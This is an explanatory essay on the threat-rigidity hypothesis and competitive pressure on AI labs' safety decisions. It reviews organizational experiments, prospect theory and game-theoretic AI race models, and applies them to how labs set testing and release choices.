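# Threat rigidity and what competitive pressure does to safety decisions at AI labs

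## What does the threat-rigidity hypothesis say?

Threat rigidity is a hypothesis in organizational research that people, groups and organizations respond to threats by taking in less information, leaving decisions to fewer people and falling back on what they already know how to do. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed it in a 1981 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, "Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior". Management scholars have cited it heavily, often to explain why firms in decline make bad decisions. AI companies are an obvious place to apply it, because they decide how carefully to test a risky technology while rivals push them to hurry. No known published study has tested it there.

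*Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) defines a threat, in this theory, as an external event or circumstance in which people, groups or organizations perceive harm coming to their vital interests. Because perception matters as much as the danger itself, a company may become rigid over an imagined danger but has no reason to do so over a real one it overlooks. The interests must also be vital, so losing a minor contract would not count, but losing the customer who pays half the wages would.

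### From threat to familiar routine

According to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, people, groups and organizations generally tend to "behave rigidly in threatening situations". This is the original definition from the 1981 article, as given in *Threat Rigidity* (Martins, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that tests and extends the theory. In the proposed causal chain, something changes in an organization's surroundings, and its decision-makers see the change as a threat. The threat then has two effects, both of which push the organization toward a rigid response.

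One effect is restriction of information. Decision-makers use fewer sources, consider fewer options and give less weight to unwelcome or unfamiliar evidence. In the original model, according to Martins, attention narrows, fewer channels carry messages, and people describe the situation in simpler "codes". For example, the chief executive might receive only the word "passed" instead of a forty-page test report.

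The other effect is constriction of control. Influence concentrates in fewer hands, usually higher up the hierarchy.

The two effects lead the organization back to the routine it has practised most, which psychologists call the dominant response. People who notice only a few features of a situation will tend to recognize it as one they have met before, and a small group of decision-makers has fewer alternatives to offer.

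If the response works, the threat shrinks and the pressure eases, but if it fails, the threat grows and the organization has more reason to narrow its attention and tighten control again.

Martins criticises the original article for using one name for two behaviours, carrying on with the current course and going back to an older one, which can look quite different from outside. A firm that keeps its strategy and a firm that drops a recent reform to return to its old strategy would both count as rigid. Martins also doubts that the two effects happen in parallel, as they do in the original model. In his account, information is restricted first, and managers then tighten control to enforce the restriction.

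### The mechanism at each level

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton claimed that the same pattern appears in individuals, groups and organizations. A set of course notes, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), describes the different mechanisms at each level. Individuals under stress rely on prior expectations and struggle to process anything new. They focus on the dominant cues in a situation and ignore peripheral ones, so they miss warnings and fail to follow directions.

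When the members of a group attribute a threat to an outside source and expect to overcome it, they draw together, support their leader, seek consensus and press one another to conform. To reach consensus, they usually ignore solutions that differ from the favoured one and give less weight to people who hold unusual positions, while the dominant members gain influence.

Some older psychology suggests why people would drift into this without being told to. *Workers Under Stress* reports 1959 experiments by Schachter in which people under threat and anxiety sought company. Schachter suggested that anxious people want to compare themselves with others in the same position. Rabbie added in 1963 that frightened people much preferred companions who were as frightened as they were to those who felt little or no fear. If that carries over to working groups, an alarmed group may not want the company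 of a calm colleague, even though it could use one then.

Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a guide to the 1981 article for people who work on speaking up in teams, describes a further claim about groupthink. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for the way close-knit groups reach agreement at the expense of good judgment. Janis attributed it to cohesion, but every case on which he built the theory involved an external threat, so the threat may be what starts the process. Staw and his co-authors also cited an experiment in which raising a group's cohesion did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

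Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, summarize a sensible rationale for the claim that control moves upward: centralizing puts responsibility with the people most central to the organization's values and goals. But the earlier evidence they collect on small groups is split. Centralization requires subordinates to defer more and leaders to listen less, and there is decent evidence that subordinates do defer more. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily under stress. Airline crews in emergencies left more to the captain and sometimes kept useful information to themselves. In one simulator study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated on the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over.

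Some of the evidence about leaders points the other way. Torrance's studies of military teams found that members deferred more under stress, but their leaders also sought other people's judgments more. Lanzetta found that four-person groups became more egalitarian as stress rose, with members asking for opinions more and competing less for leadership. So the claim that leaders stop listening under stress was already doubtful in groups before Driskell and Salas tested it.

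For a whole organization, the course notes list scarce resources, competition and a shrinking market as the typical threats. Messages overload communication channels, so managers simplify what they pass on and rely on what they already know. Authority moves to the centre, procedures become more formal, and the organization cuts costs to conserve resources. Amabile and Conti quote the article's term for this combination, a "mechanistic shift".

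Under this hypothesis, new formal procedures could equally be a sign of rigidity or of greater care. To tell which, one would have to look at whether the new rules add information to the decision or mainly specify who may decide.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based the hypothesis on a review of earlier studies and reported no new data. Psych Safety notes that the evidence on individuals comes largely from the 1940s and 1950s, and that the three literatures define threat and control in overlapping but not equivalent ways. Staw and his colleagues conceded that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A pilot who fixates on one dial and a company that cancels a research programme may behave similarly because of different causes. The parallel across levels is best treated as a well-argued proposition, and the few later tests of the theory have given mixed results.

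### When a group blames itself or expects to lose

In the 1981 argument, the predictions of greater unity and tighter control reverse if a group attributes the threat to its own deficiencies or does not expect to win. Cohesion falls, the leadership becomes unstable, dissent appears and control loosens. Many people who cite the hypothesis leave this out, and Psych Safety calls it "the part usually forgotten".

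A group closes ranks only if it blames the threat on an outside cause and expects to succeed. If it blames itself or expects to fail, it opens up. Only one of the four combinations of blame and expectation therefore leads to the behaviour the theory is famous for.

Having two branches makes the hypothesis more interesting but harder to test. A single group that stayed open-minded under threat would count against the claim that threat makes groups rigid. The two-branch version can fit either outcome unless somebody establishes, separately from the group's behaviour, whom its members blamed and what they expected. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of four decades of work on the theory, found that researchers have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments. It calls for future research to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigid responses at all.

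### Why rigidity sometimes helps

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that whether rigidity is a mistake depends on how much the world has changed. A routine usually becomes familiar because it worked. If the change is gradual, the conditions it worked in still mostly hold, and carrying out the routine quickly under central direction may be the right response. A shop that has survived several mild recessions by holding less stock will probably survive another one the same way.

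Radical change removes the basis for that confidence. If the shop's customers have moved online for good, holding less stock gives the remaining customers another reason to leave. The response fails, the threat grows, and the feedback loop makes the problem worse. Restricted information adds to the problem, because evidence that the world has changed is unfamiliar, and people under threat tend to discount unfamiliar evidence. According to Psych Safety, the original paper describes the effect as two-edged because it increases both an organization's potential for survival and its potential for extinction.

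Later writers have often dropped the favourable half of the hypothesis. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing for Resilience*, point out that "threat rigidity" has become a pejorative term, which was clearly not the original intent. Plotnick and Turoff, in *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, still say that learned responses can be effective, but that rigidity is often maladaptive against a threat that is large, new and unforeseen. Martins calls rigid responses entirely counterproductive because a crisis is necessarily different from earlier threats. That seems too strong, since it follows only if "threat" means an unprecedented crisis. Under the 1981 definition, a threat involves harm to vital interests, which an ordinary recession can cause.

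### An AI lab on both branches

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These labs publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which capabilities require which safeguards. When they release a major model, they usually also publish a system card that describes the model's capabilities, tests and risks. External evaluators are organizations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, release, pausing, disclosure or safety staffing. Setting a release date counts as a safety decision, unlike setting a subscription price, because it determines how long anyone has to test the model.

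Imagine a lab whose rival has just released a stronger model. Its leaders attribute this to the rival's larger computing budget, and they expect to catch up with a model that is nearly finished. Under the hypothesis, a group that blames a threat on an outside cause and expects to overcome it becomes more cohesive. The leaders follow the published comparisons between the two models hour by hour but leave a worrying report from an external evaluator unread. The chief executive and two deputies now decide on releases, which used to require approval from a committee that includes the head of safety. They follow a familiar routine, running the tests they ran on the previous model and then releasing the new one. Morale is high. An engineer who wants two more weeks of testing gets no support from her colleagues, though nobody has told her to be quiet.

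Whether any of this does harm depends on how the new model differs from the last one. If it is a modest improvement, the old tests cover most of what could go wrong, and deciding quickly does little harm. But the old tests may not cover the new risk at all if the model can do something its predecessor could not, such as work unattended for days.

Now suppose the same lab has an accident. Its model permanently deletes records in a customer's systems, and the lab's engineers trace the failure to a safeguard that managers removed to meet a deadline. Customers and regulators are angry enough to endanger the business, so the threat is real, but this time the staff blame the lab. The hypothesis now predicts that unity breaks down. People question the chief executive's judgment, those who objected to removing the safeguard say so openly, and the committee regains its influence over releases. More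 unwelcome information reaches the people who make decisions. Their decisions may not improve, however, because a lab whose leadership is in dispute may be unable to agree on a repair, and the engineers who understand the fault may resign.

Which branch the lab takes depends on whether people blame causes inside or outside it. Its staff could blame the rival's success on their own slow research, and its leaders could blame the accident on a careless customer. Leaders have a clear motive to prefer an outside explanation, because an inside one puts their own positions at risk.

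The reversal is also hard to apply to a whole lab, because it is a prediction about groups and a lab contains many of them. If the executives blame the customer and the safety researchers blame the executives, the hypothesis predicts that the executives will close ranks while the researchers openly dissent.

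## How well has the hypothesis held up in tests?

Since 1981, researchers have tested threat rigidity by putting groups under pressure or observing firms as they came under it. Some studies measure how much information people use, some measure who makes the decisions, and others measure only whether people keep doing what they were already doing. These measures differ enough that a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

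Gladstein and Reilly published one of the earliest direct tests, *Group Decision Making Under Threat*, in 1985. They observed 24 groups in a management simulation called Tycoon as the threat to the groups rose. Threatened groups restricted their use of information, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts constriction of control, but influence inside the groups became no more centralized. People playing a business game have little to lose, so the threat may have been too mild to make anyone seize control, though it was strong enough to change how the groups handled information.

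### Who gives way under stress

Driskell and Salas tested the claim about control with a stronger threat. They believed that nobody had yet tested it directly in small groups, although the Tycoon study had measured influence six years earlier. Their subjects were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. The researchers told those in the stress conditions to expect tear gas during the task, in a room fitted with warning signs and exhaust vents, but they released none. They also told these students that only their own final answers would count as the team's score, so the stress conditions raised both fear and personal responsibility.

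Each student judged 25 slides, deciding which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. He chose, saw his partner's choice, and then gave a final answer. The partner existed only on videotape, as either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the student, or Seaman Webster, who ranked below him. The slides had no right answer, and the researchers had the partner disagree most of the time to see how often a student kept his own answer.

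Without stress, students paired with the lieutenant kept their own answer in 57% of disagreements, and students paired with the seaman did so in 73%. Under stress, the figures fell to 41% and about 60%. The hypothesis predicts that stress makes junior partners defer more and senior partners defer less. Junior partners did defer more, but so did senior partners, by almost as much.

Driskell and Salas concluded that stress makes people at every rank more receptive to information from others, but their experiment seems to support a narrower claim. The partner gave only an answer, without reasons, to a question that had no correct answer, and frightened students may simply have trusted their own perception less. Senior students also always saw their junior partner's opinion before deciding, whereas a real manager can avoid asking for it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that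 leaders under stress dismiss advice they have already heard, but it doesn't show whether they would ask fewer people for advice.

### Holding on to a first answer

In contrast, threatened people in experiments at Leiden University clung to their own answers. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, reports three studies with Karen Jehn and Daan Scheepers on what people do when teammates disagree with them. The three researchers compared a threat state, in which people feel that a situation demands more than they can cope with, with a challenge state, in which they feel able to cope.

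In the opening study, 40 people wrote about a recent stressful event, half about one in which they had lacked control and half about one in which they had kept it. They then imagined a disagreement with two co-workers. Those who had recalled lacking control said they would defend their own view more stubbornly, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the others. They also expected to rely more on their own information. Because this study measured only what people said they would do in an imagined disagreement, the next one had people make a decision.

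One experiment had 117 students investigate a fictional road accident with four suspects. Each student received clues that pointed to the wrong man, then messages from two supposed teammates containing the missing clues. Anyone who combined all the clues could identify the culprit. Some students' teammates agreed with the wrong answer, while the other students' teammates argued for different suspects. Among students who met disagreement, each additional point on the measure of threat nearly doubled the odds of sticking with the wrong suspect rather than finding the right one. Students who scored higher on threat also used fewer of their teammates' clues.

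In this study, students who felt threatened by disagreement kept their wrong answer about as often as students whose teammates had agreed with them. Threat therefore cancelled the benefit that other students got from disagreement, but didn't make students more rigid than those whose teammates agreed with them.

The last study repeated the accident task with 51 students while sensors measured their heart activity and circulation. In a challenge state, the heart pumps more blood and the vessels relax, while in a threat state, the heart's output barely changes and resistance in the vessels stays the same or rises. Reported threat and the bodily signs of threat each predicted sticking with the wrong suspect, though both results were barely statistically significant. Neither alone predicted how much students used their teammates' clues, but students who both reported feeling threatened and showed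 the bodily signs did show that link. Across the three studies, the evidence that threat makes people rely on a first response is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that it restricts information is weaker. The students' first answer was also always wrong, so the design could not show a case where sticking with it helps.

The source of the threat may explain why sailors facing tear gas gave up their answers while students in Leiden clung to theirs. The sailors' partners had nothing to do with the gas and were a possible source of help. In Leiden, the disagreement was the threat, and students had already argued for their suspect on camera, so changing their minds meant admitting a mistake in front of others. If this is right, a group's response to pressure depends a good deal on whether the pressure comes from outside or from the colleague who brings bad news.

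Other experiments measured how well threatened groups decide. Marlene Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve threatened group members' self-esteem and used group labels to make the groups more cohesive. The combination produced poor decisions. Groups in the same position decided better if the researchers gave them an excuse in case they performed badly, which suggests that members had been protecting their image of the group.

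Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, followed 31 groups of male college students through a simulated conflict. Groups that came to feel much more threatened solved problems less well, whether or not they also grew more cohesive. But groups with high and rising cohesion also got worse, regardless of how their sense of threat changed. On this evidence, either threat or cohesion can harm problem solving, which fits poorly with the 1981 suggestion that threat, and not cohesion, sets off groupthink.

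### Choosing whether to innovate

Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, studied business decisions, which are closer to the situations the hypothesis is usually cited for. They gave two samples of 150 Americans six short business scenarios and asked whether the company should innovate. Each participant saw three scenarios framed as threats and three as opportunities. Participants chose to innovate in 65% of threats and 72% of opportunities in the first experiment, and in 58% of threats and 77% of opportunities in the second.

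The gap was much wider in the second experiment, where participants first rated how proud they would be of a success and how much they would regret a failure. Zürn and his co-authors think that dwelling on regret strengthened the effect. But adjusting for each person's expected regret reduced the estimated effect of threat by only about 3%, so regret explains very little of it. Fear of risk doesn't obviously explain it either, because participants saw innovation, compared with doing nothing, as less risky under threat than under opportunity.

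These experiments support the prediction that people under threat rely on familiar responses, but with large qualifications. Most participants still chose to innovate under threat, and they were members of the public with no company at stake. The experiments also had no neutral scenario, so opportunities may have made people bolder while threats had no effect.

### Losing control and losing money

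A firm can be threatened in at least two ways. Its executives may feel that they no longer control what happens to it, or they may expect it to lose money. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, argue that threat-rigidity research has mostly been about loss of control. Prospect theory covers the loss of money and other resources, and predicts that people take more risks to escape a loss. In the earlier research they review, managers' perceptions of the two kinds of threat correlated at between .50 and .56, so each accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. A researcher who records only that a firm was "threatened" may therefore be mixing two conditions with opposite effects.

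In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) tested whether threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions, and whether an organization's characteristics alter the response. Threats had the effects that the earlier literature predicts, both directly and in combination with those characteristics, but opportunities did not. This is probably the best support for the hypothesis at the level of whole firms, though only threats that took away control led to caution. A company with falling sales and a clear idea of how to win them back therefore probably wouldn't become rigid.

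*Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat*, a 1994 article that tests a model of how organizations respond, suggests that they meet familiar threats with existing programmes, used in a predictable order. That fits the claim about routines. But an old response is most likely to be right when the threat is familiar, so this finding can't show that threat makes organizations rigid when they ought to change.

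The prediction that control constricts also does badly at this level. *Organization Decision-Making and the Market Environment* (2025) reports that decision-making authority was more decentralized in organizations where people perceived stronger market competition, after controlling for many other characteristics. This is a correlation, and competition is not always a threat. Firms in crowded markets may also have delegated decisions long ago to react quickly. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a company is centralizing decisions just because its market is competitive.

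### Gilbert's newspapers

By the early 2000s, researchers had described some threatened firms that did almost nothing and others that spent heavily on a response. Clark Gilbert proposed a way to reconcile these findings in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a study of eight newspapers in four companies as digital media began to compete with print. He drew on 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and his observations of 24 events.

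Gilbert distinguished two kinds of inertia. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where an organization puts its money and attention, and routine rigidity is a failure to change how it uses them. A newspaper that refuses to pay for a website shows resource rigidity, while one that pays for a website but fills it with yesterday's printed pages shows routine rigidity.

Seeing digital media as a threat made newspapers more willing to invest in it but also made their routines more rigid. Newspapers that saw little danger in digital media had little reason to divert money from a profitable print business. Once managers saw it as a threat to that business, they committed money to it. But senior managers also took more authority over the new ventures, allowed less experimentation and relied on the resources they already had, so the ventures tended to copy the print newspaper.

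This explains how careful researchers could disagree about the same firm, since its spending would show a vigorous response to a threat and its working methods would show none. It also corrects the 1981 argument, which expects a threatened organization to conserve its resources. For a frontier lab, a larger safety budget would therefore be weak evidence against rigidity. The lab could double its spending on tests after a rival's release and still run the tests it designed for an older model.

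Gilbert also described a solution. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a business school's digest of later research, explains that putting the new venture in a separate unit lets the unit's managers see it as an opportunity, while the parent company keeps funding it out of a sense of threat.

Of the three effects, reliance on familiar routines has the most support from the newspaper cases. Authority also moved upward under threat at the newspapers, an effect the laboratory tests had failed to find. But the sample was only eight newspapers, with four owners among them, all in one industry. Gilbert chose them as polar types, meaning cases that differ sharply, because contrasts are easier to see between extremes. Choosing cases this way is sensible for developing a theory but poorly suited to learning how often it holds. Newspapers in the middle of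 the range might have shown a weaker pattern or none.

### When others looked again

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with data that followed companies over time. According to ESCP, the companies were German book retailers and European mobile telecom firms. Gilbert had treated perceived threat as both necessary and sufficient to free up money, but the new cases didn't fit that claim. FORRT's catalogue of replications, on its page *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's article and gives its outcome as "mixed".

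König and his co-authors blamed the problem on the use of a single scale from threat to opportunity. They instead asked whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and how much control managers think they have. Managers who expected a loss freed up money only when they felt moderately in control. Managers who expected a gain could also free up money if they thought the change especially relevant and felt firmly in control of it. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, the firm could fail both to free up money and to change its routines, because holding back money made the routines harder to change.

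This brings the case studies into line with Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, since both treat perceived control as a large part of the explanation. It may also explain why studies of "threat" get such uneven results, because researchers have used the word both for managers who feel helpless and for managers who feel pressed but capable. However, the revised theory is based on the same cases that exposed the problem, so it still needs to be tested on others.

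*Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* challenges the hypothesis more directly. Furr and Snow studied every firm in the carburetor industry over twenty years, as a new technology threatened to replace carburetors. They argue that the firms responded rationally and actively. The firms' efforts to innovate, move resources and recombine technologies led to a burst of better performance, which Furr and Snow call a "last gasp". Such a burst can displace the threatening technology or give the old firms false hope.

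This study covers a whole industry, so it avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. It is evidence against any version of the hypothesis in which threatened firms freeze, but it is less damaging to Gilbert's version. A carburetor company that makes a better carburetor is innovating while doing what it has always done. The hypothesis has never had a settled definition of rigidity, so whether this counts as rigid depends on whether one measures how hard the firm is working or how far it has moved from its usual business.

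### Which effects have the best support

Reliance on familiar responses has the most evidence. It appears in the Leiden experiments, in choices about innovation and in Gilbert's newspapers, although people in these studies usually had some reason besides threat to stick with what they knew. Restriction of information has less evidence. The Tycoon groups showed it, but the Leiden researchers could only partly repeat their own result. Constriction of control, the prediction that an organization's leaders will take over its decisions, has the least. The Tycoon groups didn't show it, Driskell and Salas found deference at both ranks, and the clearest positive case comes from eight newspapers.

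No study covered here tests the whole chain, from a threat, through less information and tighter control, to a familiar routine. In their 2025 review, DeBode and colleagues found that researchers had used the theory loosely and developed it only to a limited extent. They call for work on its boundary conditions, the circumstances in which threat should or should not produce rigidity. The 1981 article proposed some, such as whether a group blames itself and whether it expects to win, but none of the experiments above was designed to vary them.

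The review also recommends methods that can trace rigidity over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. *Managerial autism*, a study by Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues of five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the global financial crisis, concluded that rigidity can cause trouble as well as result from it. Inflexible management of employees' performance was likely to add to the stress on a firm. A researcher who visited such a firm only once, during its difficulties, could easily conclude that the crisis had made its managers rigid, even if they had been rigid before it.

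## Does pressure make organizations rigid, reckless or merely calculating?

Suppose a lab plans six weeks of testing for its next model, then cuts them to two after a rival's release. An outsider would see the same cut under any of three explanations. The lab's leaders may have become rigid, so that news of the risks no longer reaches them and they run whatever tests they know best. They may know about the risks but gamble because they are behind and want their position back. Or they may have weighed the danger of a hasty release against the consequences of losing the race and decided that two weeks was the better choice.

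The remedy depends on how pressure affects a lab. Showing leaders more safety evidence could help a rigid lab, but would do little for one that already has the evidence and races anyway. That lab would need different incentives, such as a rule that also slows its rivals.

### Gambling to get back to even

Prospect theory is the best-known account of risk-taking by people who are behind. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by how much they end up with. In one of their experiments, reproduced in FA Magazine, one group imagined receiving $1,000 and chose between a sure gain of $500 and a coin flip to gain $1,000 or nothing. Another group imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing.

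Both groups chose between the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the sure amount, while 69% of the second group gambled. Kahneman and Tversky explain this with a curve that flattens as gains or losses grow. Losing a second $500 hurts less than losing the first, so an even chance of losing $1,000 can seem better than losing $500 for certain.

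For a company, the reference point is usually an aspiration level, the performance its managers regard as acceptable. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, explain that managers may base it on the firm's own past performance or on how similar firms are doing. If a lab goes from having the best model to having the third best, its managers could feel that they are losing, even if the lab's revenue has doubled.

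Prospect theory and threat rigidity differ in their predictions about how organizations search for solutions, as well as how much risk they take. In George and colleagues' account of prospect theory, the prospect of loss makes people search faster and consider unfamiliar solutions more readily. Threat rigidity predicts a narrower search that leads to a familiar solution. The way a lab searches for options may therefore be better evidence of how pressure is affecting it than the amount of risk it takes.

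### A target to reach or a failure to avoid

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, found that managers fit neither theory neatly. Managers paid little attention to probability estimates and a great deal to critical performance targets. They also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. According to George and colleagues, the managers March and Shapira interviewed thought more risk was justified when they missed a target, but also when large assets made them confident that they still controlled the firm's future.

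March and Shapira's shifting-focus model accounts for both attitudes by adding a second reference point to the aspiration level. This is the survival point, the level of performance at which the organization fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level see a poor year as a gap to close, and they take more risk as the gap widens. If they focus on the survival point, they see the same year as a step toward failure and take less risk. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomized studies of the model, which support part of it. In one, people who focused on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it.

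Audia and Greve tested the idea using 178 yearly observations of 11 publicly traded Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. They measured risk-taking by factory expansion, since a shipbuilder can't easily get rid of specialized machinery if orders dry up. They reasoned that managers of a large firm will focus on the target because the firm can survive many bad years, while managers of a small firm will focus on survival.

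Small shipbuilders cut back on expansion when their returns fell below their own past level. Large ones either expanded more or showed no clear response, depending on how Audia and Greve measured returns and expansion. Averaging across all the firms hid this difference. The smallest firm had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. Audia and Greve also found that expansion strained the finances of small firms but not of large ones, which fits their explanation.

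Audia and Greve call the small firms' behaviour a threat-rigidity pattern, but their investment data can't show why those firms held back, because the data don't record which options managers considered. Managers may have been too anxious to think of anything bold, or they may have considered a new dry dock and sensibly decided that it could bankrupt them. Audia and Greve acknowledge both possibilities, but only the first is rigidity in the sense of the 1981 hypothesis. The sample also left out 12 unlisted builders, for which no accounts were available, and these may have been the firms with the most to fear.

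Among the shipbuilders Audia and Greve studied, falling behind the industry's average return had no significant effect on expansion. They suggest that managers thought their own firm too unusual to compare with others, and note that comparisons with rivals had strong effects in radio broadcasting, where stations are more alike. Frontier labs publish scores on the same tests, so they are probably more like radio stations than shipbuilders in this respect.

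This is also hard to apply to AI because "risk-averse" in this literature means averse to risks to the firm. For a shipbuilder, building is risky and waiting is cautious. A lab that is short of money may see waiting as the risky choice, because a late model earns nothing while the computing bills keep coming. A very risk-averse lab could therefore cut testing to protect its own survival and release a model that endangers everyone else.

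### Racing with open eyes

A race can be dangerous even if no one in it is anxious or dislikes losing. A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals trade safety against the chance of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple one, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

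When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. The last variable is enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All of them choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case the cut has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

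*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, the chance rises to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak has to skimp on safety to have any hope of winning. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 52%. The stronger team then knows exactly how large its lead is and takes only as many precautions as the lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3.

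In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, but once each team knows its own, sharing that information with rivals can reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know nothing, 56% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when all capabilities are public. The formulas therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's summary that more information creates more danger.

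Later models reach different conclusions about openness partly because they define it differently. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs under an idealized form of open source publish their capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but don't receive their knowledge, so the prize for finishing first remains. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), secrecy makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting, because a lab that can hide its internal progress for longer can build a larger lead before rivals respond.

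Labs can have a strong incentive to race even if they all understand the danger. In Gan's model, labs gain from arriving early but bear only part of the hazard their speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. The labs don't have to panic or misread the evidence to move nearly four times as fast, though the numbers depend on the calibration.

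In Armstrong's model, the harmful information is about who is ahead. Every team already knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster, so a lab in the model has no reason to avoid learning about dangers in its own product. This is where calculation and rigidity differ most clearly.

### What a racing lab does with a warning

A calculating lab may still fail to act on a warning from somebody else. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two labs, each with a private system for detecting dangers. Each lab decides whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate, and the rival knows this. If a lab shares only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, it damages trust in everything it shares.

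The model also produces a "hysteresis trap" (the abstract's term), in which labs afraid of losing their place in the race require too high a level of risk before they will act, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence for itself. A lab that is far ahead will probably see new dangers first, but its warnings will be less credible because no other lab has a model on which to reproduce them.

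Proving that a warning is true doesn't fully solve the problem. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers warnings that are always true and that the rival believes. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival who hears a warning also learns that the sender may be ahead. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders, but competitors also learned from it what the model could do.

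A rival in Ding's model accelerates if it thinks the sender is sufficiently likely to be ahead and still within reach. Advanced labs lose most when a rival accelerates, so they withhold more of their warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that a rival finds it worth accelerating only if the chance that the sender is advanced is at least 50%. A warning brings the sender a gross benefit of 1, and being chased causes a loss of 2 for an advanced lab and 1 for any other lab. Under Ding's formulas, the rival then accelerates after a quarter of warnings, and advanced labs issue warnings only two-thirds as often as other labs. If a subsidy doubles the reward for warning, labs issue twice as many warnings, but the rival accelerates after half of them.

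Ding shows that a lab's voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk, even after counting the rival's acceleration, if the lab's only reward for speaking is a lower chance of a shared accident. A lab that speeds up after a warning hasn't necessarily ignored it. It may have used the warning to fix the flaw, then sped up because it concluded that it was behind.

Even an accident might not slow calculating labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster could raise everyone's estimate of the danger and still leave a winner-takes-all race largely unchanged. To slow the race, the accident would have to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

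### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of this with people playing for money. They paired online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

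Unsafe moves also added to a player's risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could have one. The risk was highest for a player who always chose Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

Players can gain by being a little reckless. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If the maximum risk is 90%, two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival can expect about 99, because they take the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it. Armstrong's model has the same temptation, but here only the reckless player suffers from an accident.

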